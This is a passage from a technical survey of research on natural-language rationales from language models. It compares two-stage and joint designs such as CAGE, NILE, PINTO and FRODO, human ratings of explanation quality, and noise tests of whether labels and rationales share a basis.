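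Readers had to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. The researchers tested explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on five reader models, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Without special training, neither model's explanations improved the readers' predictions. After both models were trained on explanations from earlier investigations, their new explanations helped the weakest readers but misled the strongest ones, because the explanations were specific, confidently worded and often wrong.

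Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference from the NSG results. With tabular records, an explanation can list the features that mattered, and the next question changes one or two of them. A response to an open-ended prompt has far more possible causes. The system also selected behaviour because it was unexpected, so these cases are probably harder to explain than a typical response.

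People may benefit less than model readers do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested both on yes-or-no questions that need some factual reasoning. Explanations improved a weaker model reader's predictions by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger one's by about 15. Chains of thought and justifications written after the answer helped about equally.

In the same study, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to changed questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The model reader agreed with the volunteers' predictions about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected from random guessing. Some volunteers changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail in the explanation that had no bearing on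 GPT-4's next answer.

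## Two-stage models whose predictor also sees the input

Strict pipelines lose accuracy partly because the predictor cannot see the input. An input-visible pipeline (I→R; IR→O) solves that problem but loses the guarantee of faithfulness. The predictor can answer from the input alone, and someone who reads the rationale cannot tell whether it did. Researchers have since tried to build predictors that see the input but still depend on the rationale.

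### CAGE

For CAGE, Rajani and colleagues used GPT, an early OpenAI language model, to write the explanations and BERT to predict the answers. They fine-tuned GPT to write an explanation after the words "commonsense says". BERT scored each answer choice separately.

On the validation questions of CoS-E version 1.0, BERT alone answered 63.8 percent correctly and CAGE answered 72.6 percent. On the test questions, CAGE reached 64.7 percent, about ten points above the best earlier result. On version 1.11, CAGE scored 55.7 percent and BERT alone scored 56.7 percent.

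The gain on version 1.0 may come as much from GPT's knowledge as from the rationales, because BERT alone was used without a second pretrained model. When Hase and colleagues built both their two-stage models and their label-only baseline from T5, the two-stage models were no more accurate than the baseline.

BERT sometimes ignored a rationale that contained the answer. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, GPT wrote that a "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens", but BERT didn't choose the correct answer, "dresser drawers". At other times BERT relied on the rationale too much. When the team rewrote 50 explanations to be misleading, accuracy fell from 60 to 30 percent, below the baseline's 50 percent. A predictor of this kind evidently uses some rationales and not others, and its output doesn't show which ones it used.

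### Training the predictor on imperfect rationales

Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, studied the same design, which they call a rationale-enriched pipeline. They used GPT-2 to write rationales and BERT to predict labels. One version of GPT-2 learned only to write rationales, and the other was a joint model that also learned to predict labels. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

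| Rationales in training | Rationales at test | ECQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33.8 | 89.8 |
| Human | Human | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Human | Rationale-only writer | 25.3 | 84.4 |
| Rationale-only writer | Rationale-only writer | 46.0 | 86.6 |
| Human | Joint model | 23.1 | 84.3 |
| Joint model | Joint model | 46.8 | 86.3 |

A predictor trained only on human rationales learns to rely on them. On ECQA, where guessing scores 20 percent, this reliance severely hurts accuracy when the rationales come from a model. Training on generated rationales teaches the predictor to rely on them less, but it then relies less on good ones too. The predictors trained on generated ECQA rationales reached only 52.2 and 47.9 percent accuracy when Kunz and colleagues gave them human ones.

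The apparent benefit of rationales on ECQA depends on a weak baseline. Without any rationale, the BERT model of Rajani and colleagues reached 56.7 percent on five-choice CommonsenseQA questions, higher than any ECQA score with generated rationales. On e-SNLI, generated rationales lowered accuracy in every version.

The two writers were about equally useful to BERT, although their rationales differed in quality. Three of the researchers judged 28.5 percent of the rationale-only writer's ECQA rationales to be valid reasoning, compared with 10.7 percent of the joint model's. One question was about how an archaeologist felt when he saw artefacts he knew were fake, and "painful memories" was a wrong choice. The rationale-only writer's output included the objection "Painful memories is not a feeling", while the joint model produced something irrelevant about people who fear embarrassment. Kunz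 and colleagues suggest that such invented statements may still help BERT by hinting at other answers, but they did not test this.

### NILE

*NILE* writes explanations with three copies of GPT-2, one for each label in e-SNLI. Each copy trains only on human explanations of its own label, so it writes an explanation supporting that label whether or not the label is right. A second model, based on RoBERTa, then chooses among the three explanations.

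If the second model receives the sentence pair and all three explanations as one text, it can classify the pair and ignore the explanations. The "Independent" version scores each explanation separately, together with the pair, so a model that ignored the explanations would give all three labels the same score. An "Aggregate" version works similarly, but also lets evidence against entailment count towards contradiction and vice versa.

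This forces the model to use the explanations, though not necessarily their content. The model could identify which label an explanation supports from typical phrases such as "does not imply", then predict from the pair alone whether that label is correct. To prevent this, NILE's training included examples that combine a pair with explanations of the right label taken from other pairs. The model had to score the pair's own explanation higher, which it could not do using wording typical of the label.

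They tested the result by removing parts of the input and by swapping each explanation for a random one that supported the same label. The table gives validation accuracy in percent.

| Version | Full input | No explanations | No sentence pair | Swapped explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text, no borrowed explanations | 91.7 | 91.2 | 72.9 | 88.5 |
| Independent, no borrowed explanations | 91.6 | 33.8 | 69.4 | 88.1 |
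| Independent, with borrowed explanations | 91.3 | 33.8 | 46.1 | 35.3 |
| Aggregate, with borrowed explanations | 91.2 | 33.8 | 40.7 | 31.6 |

The explanations add little to the accuracy of the model that reads one text. Removing the explanations necessarily reduces the Independent model without borrowed explanations to chance accuracy, because its three inputs become identical. But when the explanations are swapped for ones about different sentences, this model is still right 88.1 percent of the time, so it was mostly using the explanations' wording to identify the label.

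Training on explanations taken from other examples reduces the model's accuracy to chance when explanations are swapped at test time, as it should if the model checks whether an explanation fits the input. This evidence is limited because the test closely resembles the training. A model could pass by checking that the explanation mentions the right people and objects, without following its reasoning. The NILE paper accepts that other shortcuts may remain, but argues that the design makes them easy to test for.

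The dependence reduces accuracy only slightly on data similar to the training data. On the e-SNLI test set, the Independent version scored 90.73 percent, compared with 91.49 for a model that chose its label without explanations. Versions of NILE whose second model saw only the three explanations scored between 84.13 and 88.11. The reduction was larger on MultiNLI, which none of the models had trained on. There, the Independent version scored 72.91 percent, compared with 79.29 for the model without explanations.

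### Limiting the predictor's capacity

In *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation*, Latcinnik and Berant (2020) tried another way to stop the predictor from ignoring the text. Their generator reads a commonsense question without its answer choices and writes a few words, which they call a hypothesis. They train it without human rationales by passing an approximate gradient from the predictor back through the generated words.

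When the predictor was a large pretrained model, it learned to do without the hypothesis. Its accuracy was 70.0 percent with the hypothesis and 70.0 percent without it, and the generated words were meaningless. Latcinnik and Berant therefore trained the generator with a second, very simple predictor as well. This one never sees the question. It represents each word as a vector and scores an answer a against a hypothesis c by their average similarity:

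score(a) = average of e_w · e_v, over all words w in c and v in a

Such a predictor encodes almost no knowledge, so the generator has to supply words related to the answer. For the question "what would use a musical instrument?", whose answer is "orchestra", one version produced "band orchestra music concert sing".

When training included both predictors, the large one reached 70.9 percent, almost the same as an ordinary model's 71.0 percent. Blanking out the hypothesis at test time lowered this to 60.7 percent. The unfamiliar blank may have caused some of that drop, because the predictor had always trained with a hypothesis. The method also limits what the text can explain. A list of words similar to the answer shows which answers the generator favored, but it is closer to a set of guesses than to a reason.

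### PINTO

*PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) combines separate rationales for each answer choice with a training penalty meant to make the predictor rely on them. The rationales come from GPT-NeoX, a language model with 20 billion parameters, used without fine-tuning. The prompt contains seven questions with their choices, correct answers and human-written rationales, followed by a new question and one of its choices presented as the answer. GPT-NeoX writes a rationale for that choice, and the process repeats for every other choice.

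Wang and colleagues assumed that a model would have trouble finding true facts to support a wrong answer, so the correct choice would usually get the best rationale. One question was where to put leftover cake. For "refrigerator", GPT-NeoX wrote that a refrigerator stores food, and for "oven", that an oven bakes cakes. Both statements are true, but only the one about the refrigerator supports its answer.

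The predictor is T5-Base. For each choice a_i, it reads the question, all the choices and the rationale r_i. Its score s_i is the average log-probability that it gives to the words of a_i. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(a_i | I, R) = exp(s_i) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The standard loss rewards a high probability for the correct answer. Here y_i is 1 for the correct choice and 0 for the others:

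L_standard = − Σ_i y_i · log P(a_i | I, R)

The counterfactual loss uses damaged rationales R′. In half of the training batches, on average, the predictor cannot see the rationale at all. In the rest, random words replace 30 percent of it. The target also becomes less certain:

L_counterfactual = − Σ_i y′_i · log P(a_i | I, R′), where y′_i = (1 − ε) · y_i + ε / n

Here n is the number of choices and ε is a setting between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses. For example, with five choices and ε = 0.5, the target is 0.6 for the correct answer and 0.1 for each of the others. The loss therefore penalizes a predictor that assigns 99 percent probability to its answer without a readable rationale. However, the correct answer still has the highest target, so the loss does not stop the predictor from answering from the question alone.

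#### Results

Wang and colleagues compared PINTO with two joint T5-Base models trained on rationales that GPT-NeoX wrote while answering the questions. They tested the models on CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts), OpenBookQA (four-choice science questions) and QASC (eight-choice science questions). "Standard pipeline" is PINTO without the counterfactual loss. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then LAS.

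| Model | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 58.68 / – | 58.12 / – | 55.85 / – | 35.58 / – |
| Joint, rationale-first | 51.97 / 11.30 | 50.20 / 1.29 | 48.90 / 13.76 | 33.34 / 31.82 |
| Joint, answer-first | 55.77 / 6.86 | 54.61 / −2.68 | 50.25 / 12.30 | 34.53 / 18.48 |
| NILE, rebuilt with T5 | 57.60 / 18.23 | 57.31 / 2.17 | – | – |
| Standard pipeline | 59.48 / 18.75 | 57.11 / 1.50 | 56.65 / 17.03 | 37.50 / 37.91 |
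| PINTO | 61.67 / 24.22 | 60.87 / 3.35 | 58.85 / 18.02 | 37.82 / 38.98 |

PINTO is the most accurate model in the table on all four datasets, and both joint models are less accurate than a model without rationales. The CommonsenseQA results are the most reliable, since accuracy there varied by only about 0.3 points between runs. On StrategyQA, PINTO leads the model without rationales by 2.75 points, which is about as much as accuracy varied between runs.

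Much of PINTO's advantage over the joint models comes from the two-stage design rather than the new loss. On CommonsenseQA, the standard pipeline already leads the answer-first model by 3.71 points in accuracy and 11.89 in LAS, compared with 5.90 and 17.36 for PINTO. The joint models also learned from rationales by GPT-NeoX, which answered only 38.41 percent of these questions correctly when it wrote its own rationale and answer, so many of those rationales presumably defended wrong answers. PINTO's writer produced a rationale for every choice and did not have to pick one.

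PINTO also led when the models trained on one dataset and answered questions from another. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Trained on → tested on | No rationales | Joint, rationale-first | Joint, answer-first | PINTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA → OpenBookQA | 32.05 | 24.85 | 25.10 | 34.90 |
| CommonsenseQA → QASC | 39.17 | 31.43 | 32.26 | 42.25 |
| OpenBookQA → CommonsenseQA | 24.87 | 23.05 | 26.43 | 27.66 |
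| QASC → CommonsenseQA | 45.74 | 43.16 | 45.17 | 48.03 |
| QASC → OpenBookQA | 34.90 | 31.55 | 30.50 | 35.75 |

The leads over the model without rationales range from 0.85 to 3.08 points. Several of the scores themselves are low; for comparison, guessing gets 25 percent on OpenBookQA and 20 percent on CommonsenseQA.

#### How much PINTO uses its rationales

Wang and colleagues directly tested whether the predictor depends on its rationales. They gave GPT-NeoX the wrong question with the original answer choices, then passed the resulting rationales to the predictor along with the original question. A predictor that relies on its rationales should become less accurate. PINTO's accuracy fell by 2.62 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.55 on OpenBookQA, while the standard pipeline's fell by 0.88 and 0.35.

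PINTO is therefore more sensitive to its rationales than the standard pipeline, but not very sensitive. After a drop of 2.62 points, its accuracy is about 59 percent, slightly above that of the model that never had rationales. On a comparable test, NILE fell from 91 percent to chance. The rationales in PINTO's test still discussed the right answer choices, so they were not entirely useless, but most of PINTO's correct answers evidently do not require a rationale about the question.

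PINTO scored 61.10 percent on CommonsenseQA when GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) wrote the rationales and 61.32 percent when GPT-3 (175 billion) did. This also suggests that the predictor draws little of its knowledge from the rationales, since otherwise a writer more than 100 times larger should have helped more. The larger writer did raise LAS, from 14.63 to 23.54.

The gain in LAS also depended on the predictor. With the larger RoBERTa-Large in place of T5-Base, PINTO had an LAS of 29.36 on CommonsenseQA, and the standard pipeline had 29.50. PINTO was still slightly more accurate, at 74.73 percent to the pipeline's 73.98 percent.

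Even when the predictor uses the rationales, it may choose an answer because of the rationale for a different one. One StrategyQA question is whether every astronaut has survived their space journey. The rationale for "yes" was that astronauts have died in space, which is a good reason to answer "no". The rationale for "no" was that Yuri Gagarin died in a plane crash. PINTO correctly answered "no", but a user who saw only the rationale for that answer would see an irrelevant fact.

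#### The cost of a large writer

PINTO runs GPT-NeoX, the 20-billion-parameter model that writes its rationales, once for every answer choice, or five times for each CommonsenseQA question. The joint models need GPT-NeoX only during training and afterwards run as a single network of 220 million parameters. A comparison at equal inference compute would be more favourable to the joint models than a comparison of accuracy alone.

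A very large model may also do better without a second one. GPT-3, prompted to write its reasoning and then its answer, reached 73.50 percent on CommonsenseQA, about 12 points more than PINTO with GPT-3 as its writer. PINTO prompts the writer to defend every choice equally, so the predictor gets no information about which answer the writer would have picked. However, the rationales GPT-3 wrote for its own answers had a LAS of only 1.38, so they did little to help a small model predict those answers.

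### Training the predictor to change its answer

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, went further than lowering confidence. Their system, FRODO, trains its predictor on two rationales for the same question, one that leads to the correct answer and one that leads to a different answer. The predictor has to follow each:

L_LM = − log P(correct answer | I, correct rationale)

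L_counter = − log P(other answer | I, counterfactual rationale)

A third term trains the predictor to score the correct answer higher with the correct rationale than with the counterfactual one. The question is the same in both cases, so the predictor cannot minimize these losses by reading the question alone. FRODO also trains its writer, a separate model, to prefer correct rationales to counterfactual and irrelevant ones.

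With T5-Large models of 770 million parameters, FRODO scored 70.2 percent on OpenBookQA and 64.2 on QASC. An ordinary two-model pipeline scored 65.5 and 59.4, and a model without rationales scored 65.0 and 58.6. FRODO and the pipeline both use one model to write the rationale and another to predict the answer, so the difference between their scores reflects training methods and is not evidence about joint models.

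Using the three-billion-parameter T5, Paul and colleagues then measured how much accuracy fell when GPT-4 supplied counterfactual rationales. On StrategyQA, the drop was 39.9 points for FRODO and 32.2 for the ordinary pipeline. On QuaRel, a set of questions about how quantities affect each other, the drops were 31.2 and 29.2. A larger drop shows that the model depends more on the rationale, but also means that a bad rationale lowers accuracy more. The researchers judged only 59 percent of the trained writer's rationales for OpenBookQA to be relevant.

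### Pipelines with current language models

Newer models seem less likely to ignore a rationale from another source. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave a reasoning model both the problem and a chain of thought that another reasoning model had written, which replaced its own. They used 100 medical calculations based on patient notes, and had a separate model delete any explicit statement of the answer from the chains of thought.

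A good chain from another model helped the weaker models. OpenThinker-7B scored 24 percent with its own chain and 44 percent with one from the larger GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B scored 43 percent with its own chain but only 26 percent with OpenThinker-7B's. It could also see the problem, and it scored 45 percent with no chain, so it could have done better by ignoring OpenThinker-7B's chain. Sharing a chain raised the rate at which models gave the same answer from 25 percent to as much as 66 percent, but some of those shared answers were wrong.

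Small differences between models would mean little with only 100 problems, but these differences are large. They show that the chain influences the answer, but not that it is fully faithful. In a calculation, a chain without its last line may still contain nearly everything needed to produce the answer. Pal and colleagues found much smaller changes in accuracy on a second benchmark, where models infer an instruction from examples.

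The overdose study by Gupta and colleagues compares a joint model with input-visible pipelines. In one pipeline, the predictor received the investigator's report and the same kind of standard statements that the joint model had to write. In another, the predictor received the report and the sentences that a small medical model had extracted from the report. The scores are macro-F1.

| Model | No rationale | Joint model | Pipeline with statements and report | Pipeline with extracted sentences and report |
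|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.811 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.766 | 0.768 | 0.776 | 0.831 |

Both pipelines beat the joint model. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference between this result and that of Wiegreffe and colleagues to their own predictor's access to the report. The comparison with standard statements is fairer because the rationales are of the same kind, and in that comparison the pipeline's lead is small for Qwen3. For about 60 percent of the reports, the statements came from experts' annotations, which may have favoured the pipeline, since the joint model had to write its own. On the reports that experts had not annotated, Qwen3's joint model was ahead, at 0.747 compared with 0.705.

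Extracted sentences helped more, and they let an expert check the evidence before the predictor used it. In one case, the extractor selected only statements that no drugs were found and that the family knew of no drug use, and the predictor wrongly ruled out an overdose. An expert could have corrected that selection. In another case, the extractor found a cut straw, a loose pill and powder, but the predictor still ruled out an overdose. Correcting the rationale would not have helped, because it already contained the evidence.

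## Human judgments of rationale quality

A rationale can help a trained model predict an answer and still seem wrong or useless to a person. Researchers therefore also ask people to judge rationales, usually with one of four questions.

| Question | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Is this a correct explanation of the right label? | Whether the reasoning is valid by the grader's standards |
| Does this explanation support the model's label? | Whether the rationale fits the label, even if the label is wrong |
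| Which of these explanations is better? | Relative preference, even if both are poor |
| Which words in the input justify the label? | How far the model's highlights overlap with a person's |

All four measure some form of plausibility. The FRESH user study, where people guessed the label from the rationale, measured sufficiency instead.

### Grading a joint model and two pipelines

Camburu and colleagues began grading explanations by hand because BLEU scores were so uninformative. Their joint model's explanations scored 22.40, almost the same as the 22.51 that one annotator's explanations scored against those of two others. But the team read the model's explanations for the first 100 test pairs and found that most were wrong.

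A correct explanation scored 1 point, an incorrect one scored 0, and one that gave only some of the required reasons scored a fraction of a point. An explanation of entailment had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was not in the premise, while one good reason was enough for the other labels. The team counted only the 80 pairs that the joint model had labelled correctly, since its explanation of a wrong label could not be correct.

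The table also gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the words of human explanations, so lower is better.

| Model | Correct explanations (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 34.68 | 10.58 |
| Strict pipeline, plain | 49.8 | 8.95 |
| Strict pipeline, with attention | 64.27 | 6.1 |

Camburu and colleagues say they restricted the joint model's results to correctly labelled pairs, but they don't mention this restriction for the pipelines. If the pipelines' percentages cover all 100 pairs, a comparison on equal terms would probably favour the pipelines even more.

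In the 2018 experiment by Camburu and colleagues, the pipelines were about 2.3 points less accurate than the joint model but wrote better explanations, according to manual grades. Ross and colleagues later wrote that joint models had been found to be more accurate than pipelines and to produce "higher-quality rationales", citing both Camburu and colleagues and Wiegreffe and colleagues. The 2018 experiment supports the claim about accuracy but conflicts with the claim about quality. Wiegreffe and colleagues' evidence on quality comes from automatic simulation scores, which may partly reflect the joint model's more accurate labels.

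The grades are not strong evidence for pipelines either. Only one pipeline had attention, which accounts for about half of its 30-point lead over the joint model. The plain pipeline, which is the fairer comparison, led by 15 points. With samples this small, chance alone could produce a difference of about 14 points.

The team also chose the joint model's settings for label accuracy, which led to an explanation decoder half the size of the pipelines' (512 units instead of 1,024). Choosing the settings for explanation quality might have closed some of the gap. However, the joint model's decoder had the advantage of receiving the predicted label before it generated an explanation, and that label was always correct on the pairs that counted. The pipelines generated their explanations without a label.

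In the GPT-2 experiment by Kunz and colleagues, the rationale-only model also ranked above the joint model. The two experiments suggest that a model may write better rationales if it has no other task. Both experiments were small and used models that are now very old.

### Crowd ratings and label leakage

Crowdworkers can rate many more rationales than researchers can, but their ratings are harder to interpret. Hase and colleagues gave workers 200 examples from each of two datasets, CoS-E and e-SNLI. Each example came with five rationales in random order, one from a person and one from each of the four models in the study's two-by-two design.

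Workers rated how well each rationale explained the chosen answer on a scale of 1 to 5, regardless of whether the rationale was literally true. Hase and colleagues told them to give low ratings to rationales that contradicted the answer, only repeated it, or made an empty claim such as "this is the only/best choice". The researchers discarded responses from workers who gave high ratings to rationales that clearly contradicted the chosen answer, which left 902 of 1,200 responses.

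The table gives average ratings according to whether the rationale leaked the label and how it affected the T5 reader's prediction.

| Rationales | Misled the reader | Made no difference | Helped the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E, leaking | 2.39 | 2.65 | 2.58 |
| CoS-E, not leaking | 2.31 | 2.40 | 2.28 |
| e-SNLI, leaking | 2.96 | 3.25 | 3.18 |
| e-SNLI, not leaking | 2.78 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Leaking rationales had higher ratings in every column. Rationales that helped the reader did not consistently get higher ratings than those that misled it, although some of these groups were small and had wide margins of error. In a regression, leakage was the best predictor of ratings on both datasets and was associated with an increase of 0.21 points on CoS-E and 0.27 on e-SNLI.

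A good reason often implies the answer, so this doesn't mean that the workers were careless. But an average rating cannot separate a good reason from wording that makes the label obvious. A model that receives a label before it explains can easily produce such wording, so crowd ratings may favour answer-conditioned designs even if their reasoning is no better. Hase and colleagues used the ratings to test their measure, not to rank the four designs.

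### Does the explanation support the label?

Narang and colleagues asked crowdworkers only whether an explanation supported the predicted label. Five workers judged each of 100 examples per dataset, and the majority answer was used. The table compares explanations from the 11-billion-parameter WT5, a joint model, with those that came with each dataset.

| Dataset | WT5's explanations accepted (%) | Dataset's explanations accepted (%) |
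|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90 | 78 |
| CoS-E | 30 | 16 |
| Movie reviews | 94 | 99 |
| MultiRC | 50 | 51 |

Narang and colleagues concluded that WT5 explained its answers at a human or superhuman level. However, the human standard was sometimes very low. On CoS-E, where the human explanations were noisy, raters accepted WT5's explanations nearly twice as often as the human ones, but still rejected 70 percent of WT5's.

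An explanation can also support an answer without giving much of a reason for it. When asked what you can use to store a book while travelling, WT5 chose "backpack" and gave the explanation "books are often found in backpacks". This fits the answer but doesn't explain why a backpack is better than a suitcase, another of the choices. For movie reviews and MultiRC, the explanations are passages extracted from the text, and raters saw only one at a time. They could reject an irrelevant passage but couldn't tell whether the text contained a better one.

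WT5 could also write acceptable explanations for datasets that came without any explanations. After it was trained on e-SNLI's explanations and on labels from MNLI, a more varied inference dataset, raters accepted 82 percent of its explanations for MNLI.

In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) used a stricter test on joint models trained on only 48 examples per task. The models learned to write an answer, then "because", then an explanation. Three crowdworkers judged whether each explanation justified the answer, choosing "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no", scored as 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0. For each model and task, they judged 360 examples the model had answered correctly, with a human explanation shown alongside the model's.

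The table gives average scores out of 100. The first three models are versions of T5, and GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters.

| Task | 200 million | 770 million | 2.8 billion | GPT-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (e-SNLI) | 16.7 | 32.7 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Commonsense questions (ECQA) | 25.5 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 45.1 | 70.9 |
| Choosing the less sensible sentence | 13.8 | 25.6 | 33.4 | 42.2 | 77.2 |
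| Detecting offensive posts | 58.0 | 61.8 | 64.2 | 72.7 | 79.8 |
| Average | 28.5 | 37.6 | 43.4 | 50.6 | 76.3 |

Larger models wrote more convincing explanations on every task, but even GPT-3's explanations scored about 26 points below human-written ones on average. The high scores on the task of identifying offensive posts are misleading because every inoffensive post had the same explanation in the training data, "This post does not imply anything offensive", and raters nearly always accepted it. On offensive posts alone, GPT-3's explanations scored 52.6 and human-written ones scored 64.9.

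Scores also depended on the label. GPT-3 scored 66.0 on neutral sentence pairs but only 27.1 on entailments. People also scored lowest on entailments, at 63.5, compared with 87.9 on neutral pairs. A model could therefore seem to explain better because its sample contained fewer entailments, so Marasović and colleagues balanced the labels.

*ZARA* (2023), a later paper on small self-rationalizing models, warns that judging explanations only for correct answers may overestimate their quality. This practice also means that each model is judged on different examples. GPT-3 answered 65.4 percent of the e-SNLI examples correctly and the largest T5 answered 87.4 percent, so GPT-3's sample may have contained easier pairs.

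Raters often disagreed about commonsense explanations. Marasović and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was between 0.45 and 0.73 for most models and tasks, but only 0.12 for GPT-3 on the commonsense questions. GPT-3's score of 45.1 on those questions is therefore an average of ratings from people who agreed only slightly more often than chance.

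Neither of these studies included a pipeline. They show that larger joint models can write more convincing explanations, but not whether a separate explanation model of the same size would do better.

### Overlap with human highlights

For extractive rationales, researchers can collect human highlights once and compare any number of models with them. *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) does this with four language models from the Llama and Mistral families. Each model classified a text and, if it was right, listed the words that supported its answer. The paper also applies layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the score for an answer back through the network to estimate how much each input word contributed.

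On English film reviews, three of the models had kappas of 0.53 to 0.60 with human highlights, and the fourth, Mixtral, had 0.32 to 0.35. LRP's choices agreed little or not at all with people's. The models did less well on news articles about forced labour, with kappas of 0.24 to 0.44 for signs of physical and sexual violence and only 0.06 to 0.16 for the vaguer category of "abuse of vulnerability".

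Even on film reviews, the models matched people's highlights only after Brandl and Eberle told them how many words to choose. Before that, they selected about 80 percent of the words, while people had marked about 30 percent. The models may also have seen these reviews, and perhaps even the highlights, during training.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, reached a different conclusion. They prompted models to list words as rationales, then compared these with words chosen by three methods based on attention or gradients. For Llama-3-8B, the table shows the overlap with human highlights as an F1 score out of 100. Input×Gradient estimates a word's importance from its vector and the gradient of the answer.

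| Dataset | Random words | Prompted, original model | Input×Gradient, original model | Prompted, fine-tuned | Input×Gradient, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 26.5 | 43.1 | 44.6 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 28.8 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 36.3 |
| Medical biographies | 22.0 | 60.0 | 45.6 | 59.8 | 46.7 |

Across three open models and three datasets, the best of the attention and gradient methods beat prompting in five of the nine model-dataset pairs before fine-tuning and in seven afterwards. Some of these wins mean little, because on FEVER Input×Gradient barely beat randomly chosen words and prompting did worse than random. On the medical biographies, where the task is to identify a person's medical occupation, prompting usually did better.

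The two studies used different tasks and different ways of tracing a decision back to words, so they don't directly contradict each other. Brandl and Eberle asked for highlights only after a correct answer, while Fayyaz and colleagues asked every model to justify the correct label, even if it would have chosen another. In that setup, a model's highlights could match the human ones perfectly even though the model would have chosen a different label.

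People don't always agree on which words matter. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports an agreement score of only 0.46, where 1 is perfect, for highlights in hate speech. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that comparing a model with a single human explanation penalizes equally valid alternatives. Brandl and Eberle cite earlier research in which people did not necessarily prefer human free-text explanations to those written by language models.

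### Why a convincing rationale may not be faithful

People who judge a rationale see the input, the answer and the explanation, but not the computation that produced the answer. So two models that reached the same answer in different ways could get the same score for the same rationale, as in simulation tests.

In Brandl and Eberle's results, agreement with people was a poor guide to how much a set of words mattered to the model. They hid the highlighted words and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell. Hiding the words chosen by people, by the model or by LRP had broadly similar effects, although LRP's choices overlapped very little with the other two. Sun similarly found that, for chains of thought, plausibility to people and current measures of faithfulness need not improve together.

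Raters may also lack the knowledge to judge whether an explanation is correct. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms that could convince a layperson, although a doctor would notice its flawed reasoning.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The participants were in five groups of 25, which differed in what they saw with each answer.

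| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Accurate judgments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 53 | 54 |
| R1's full reasoning | 76 | 55 | 60 |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 65 | 52 | 56 |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 75 | 58 | 58 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68 | 47 | 60 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The figures support a weaker version of this claim. Both increased acceptance mostly for correct answers, while acceptance of wrong answers rose by only 2 to 5 points. Still, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers with either kind of explanation. Only the group that saw arguments on both sides accepted clearly fewer wrong answers than the group that saw no explanation.

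Participants also rated how well the explanations helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They gave R1's own reasoning and its summaries the lowest ratings. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the other explanations after R1 had answered, so they could not have influenced R1's answer.

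## Intervention tests on trained joint models

A joint model might learn to predict labels and to imitate human rationales as two separate skills, and neither human ratings nor simulation tests can rule this out. Researchers can look for a link by changing the input and observing both outputs. If the label and the rationale have a common basis, input damage that ruins one should usually ruin the other. With a two-stage model such as PINTO, researchers can damage the rationale and see whether the predictor's answer changes. An answer-first joint model chooses its label before it writes the rationale, so researchers have to change the input instead.

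### Adding noise

Wiegreffe and colleagues call their first test robustness equivalence. They ran it on their joint T5-Base models in four steps:

1. T5 turns each input token into a vector called an embedding. At test time, the researchers added random noise to every embedding, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ².
2. They counted how many labels changed and measured the model's accuracy.
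3. They scored the rationales that the model wrote from the noisy input, using the quality score described earlier (a reader's accuracy with the input and rationale, minus accuracy with the input alone).
4. They increased the variance and compared the noise levels at which labels and rationales failed.

The table shows what happened to the hamburger question.

| Variance | Label | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
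| 0 | have fun | The one quoted earlier, that people are only trying to have fun |
| 10 | have fun | "eating a hamburger with friends is fun" |
| 15 | have fun | Almost the same as at 0, but mentions the hamburger and friends |
| 20 | None, only fragments of the question | "a hamburger is a hamburger" |
| 30 | None | None, only "a indigestion:" over and over |
| 35 | None | None, only a string of punctuation marks |

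The results for CoS-E v1.0 as a whole were similar. Label accuracy and rationale quality both stayed fairly stable up to a variance of about 15. Accuracy fell most steeply between 15 and 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that labels and rationales were strongly associated for CoS-E v1.11 and e-SNLI as well.

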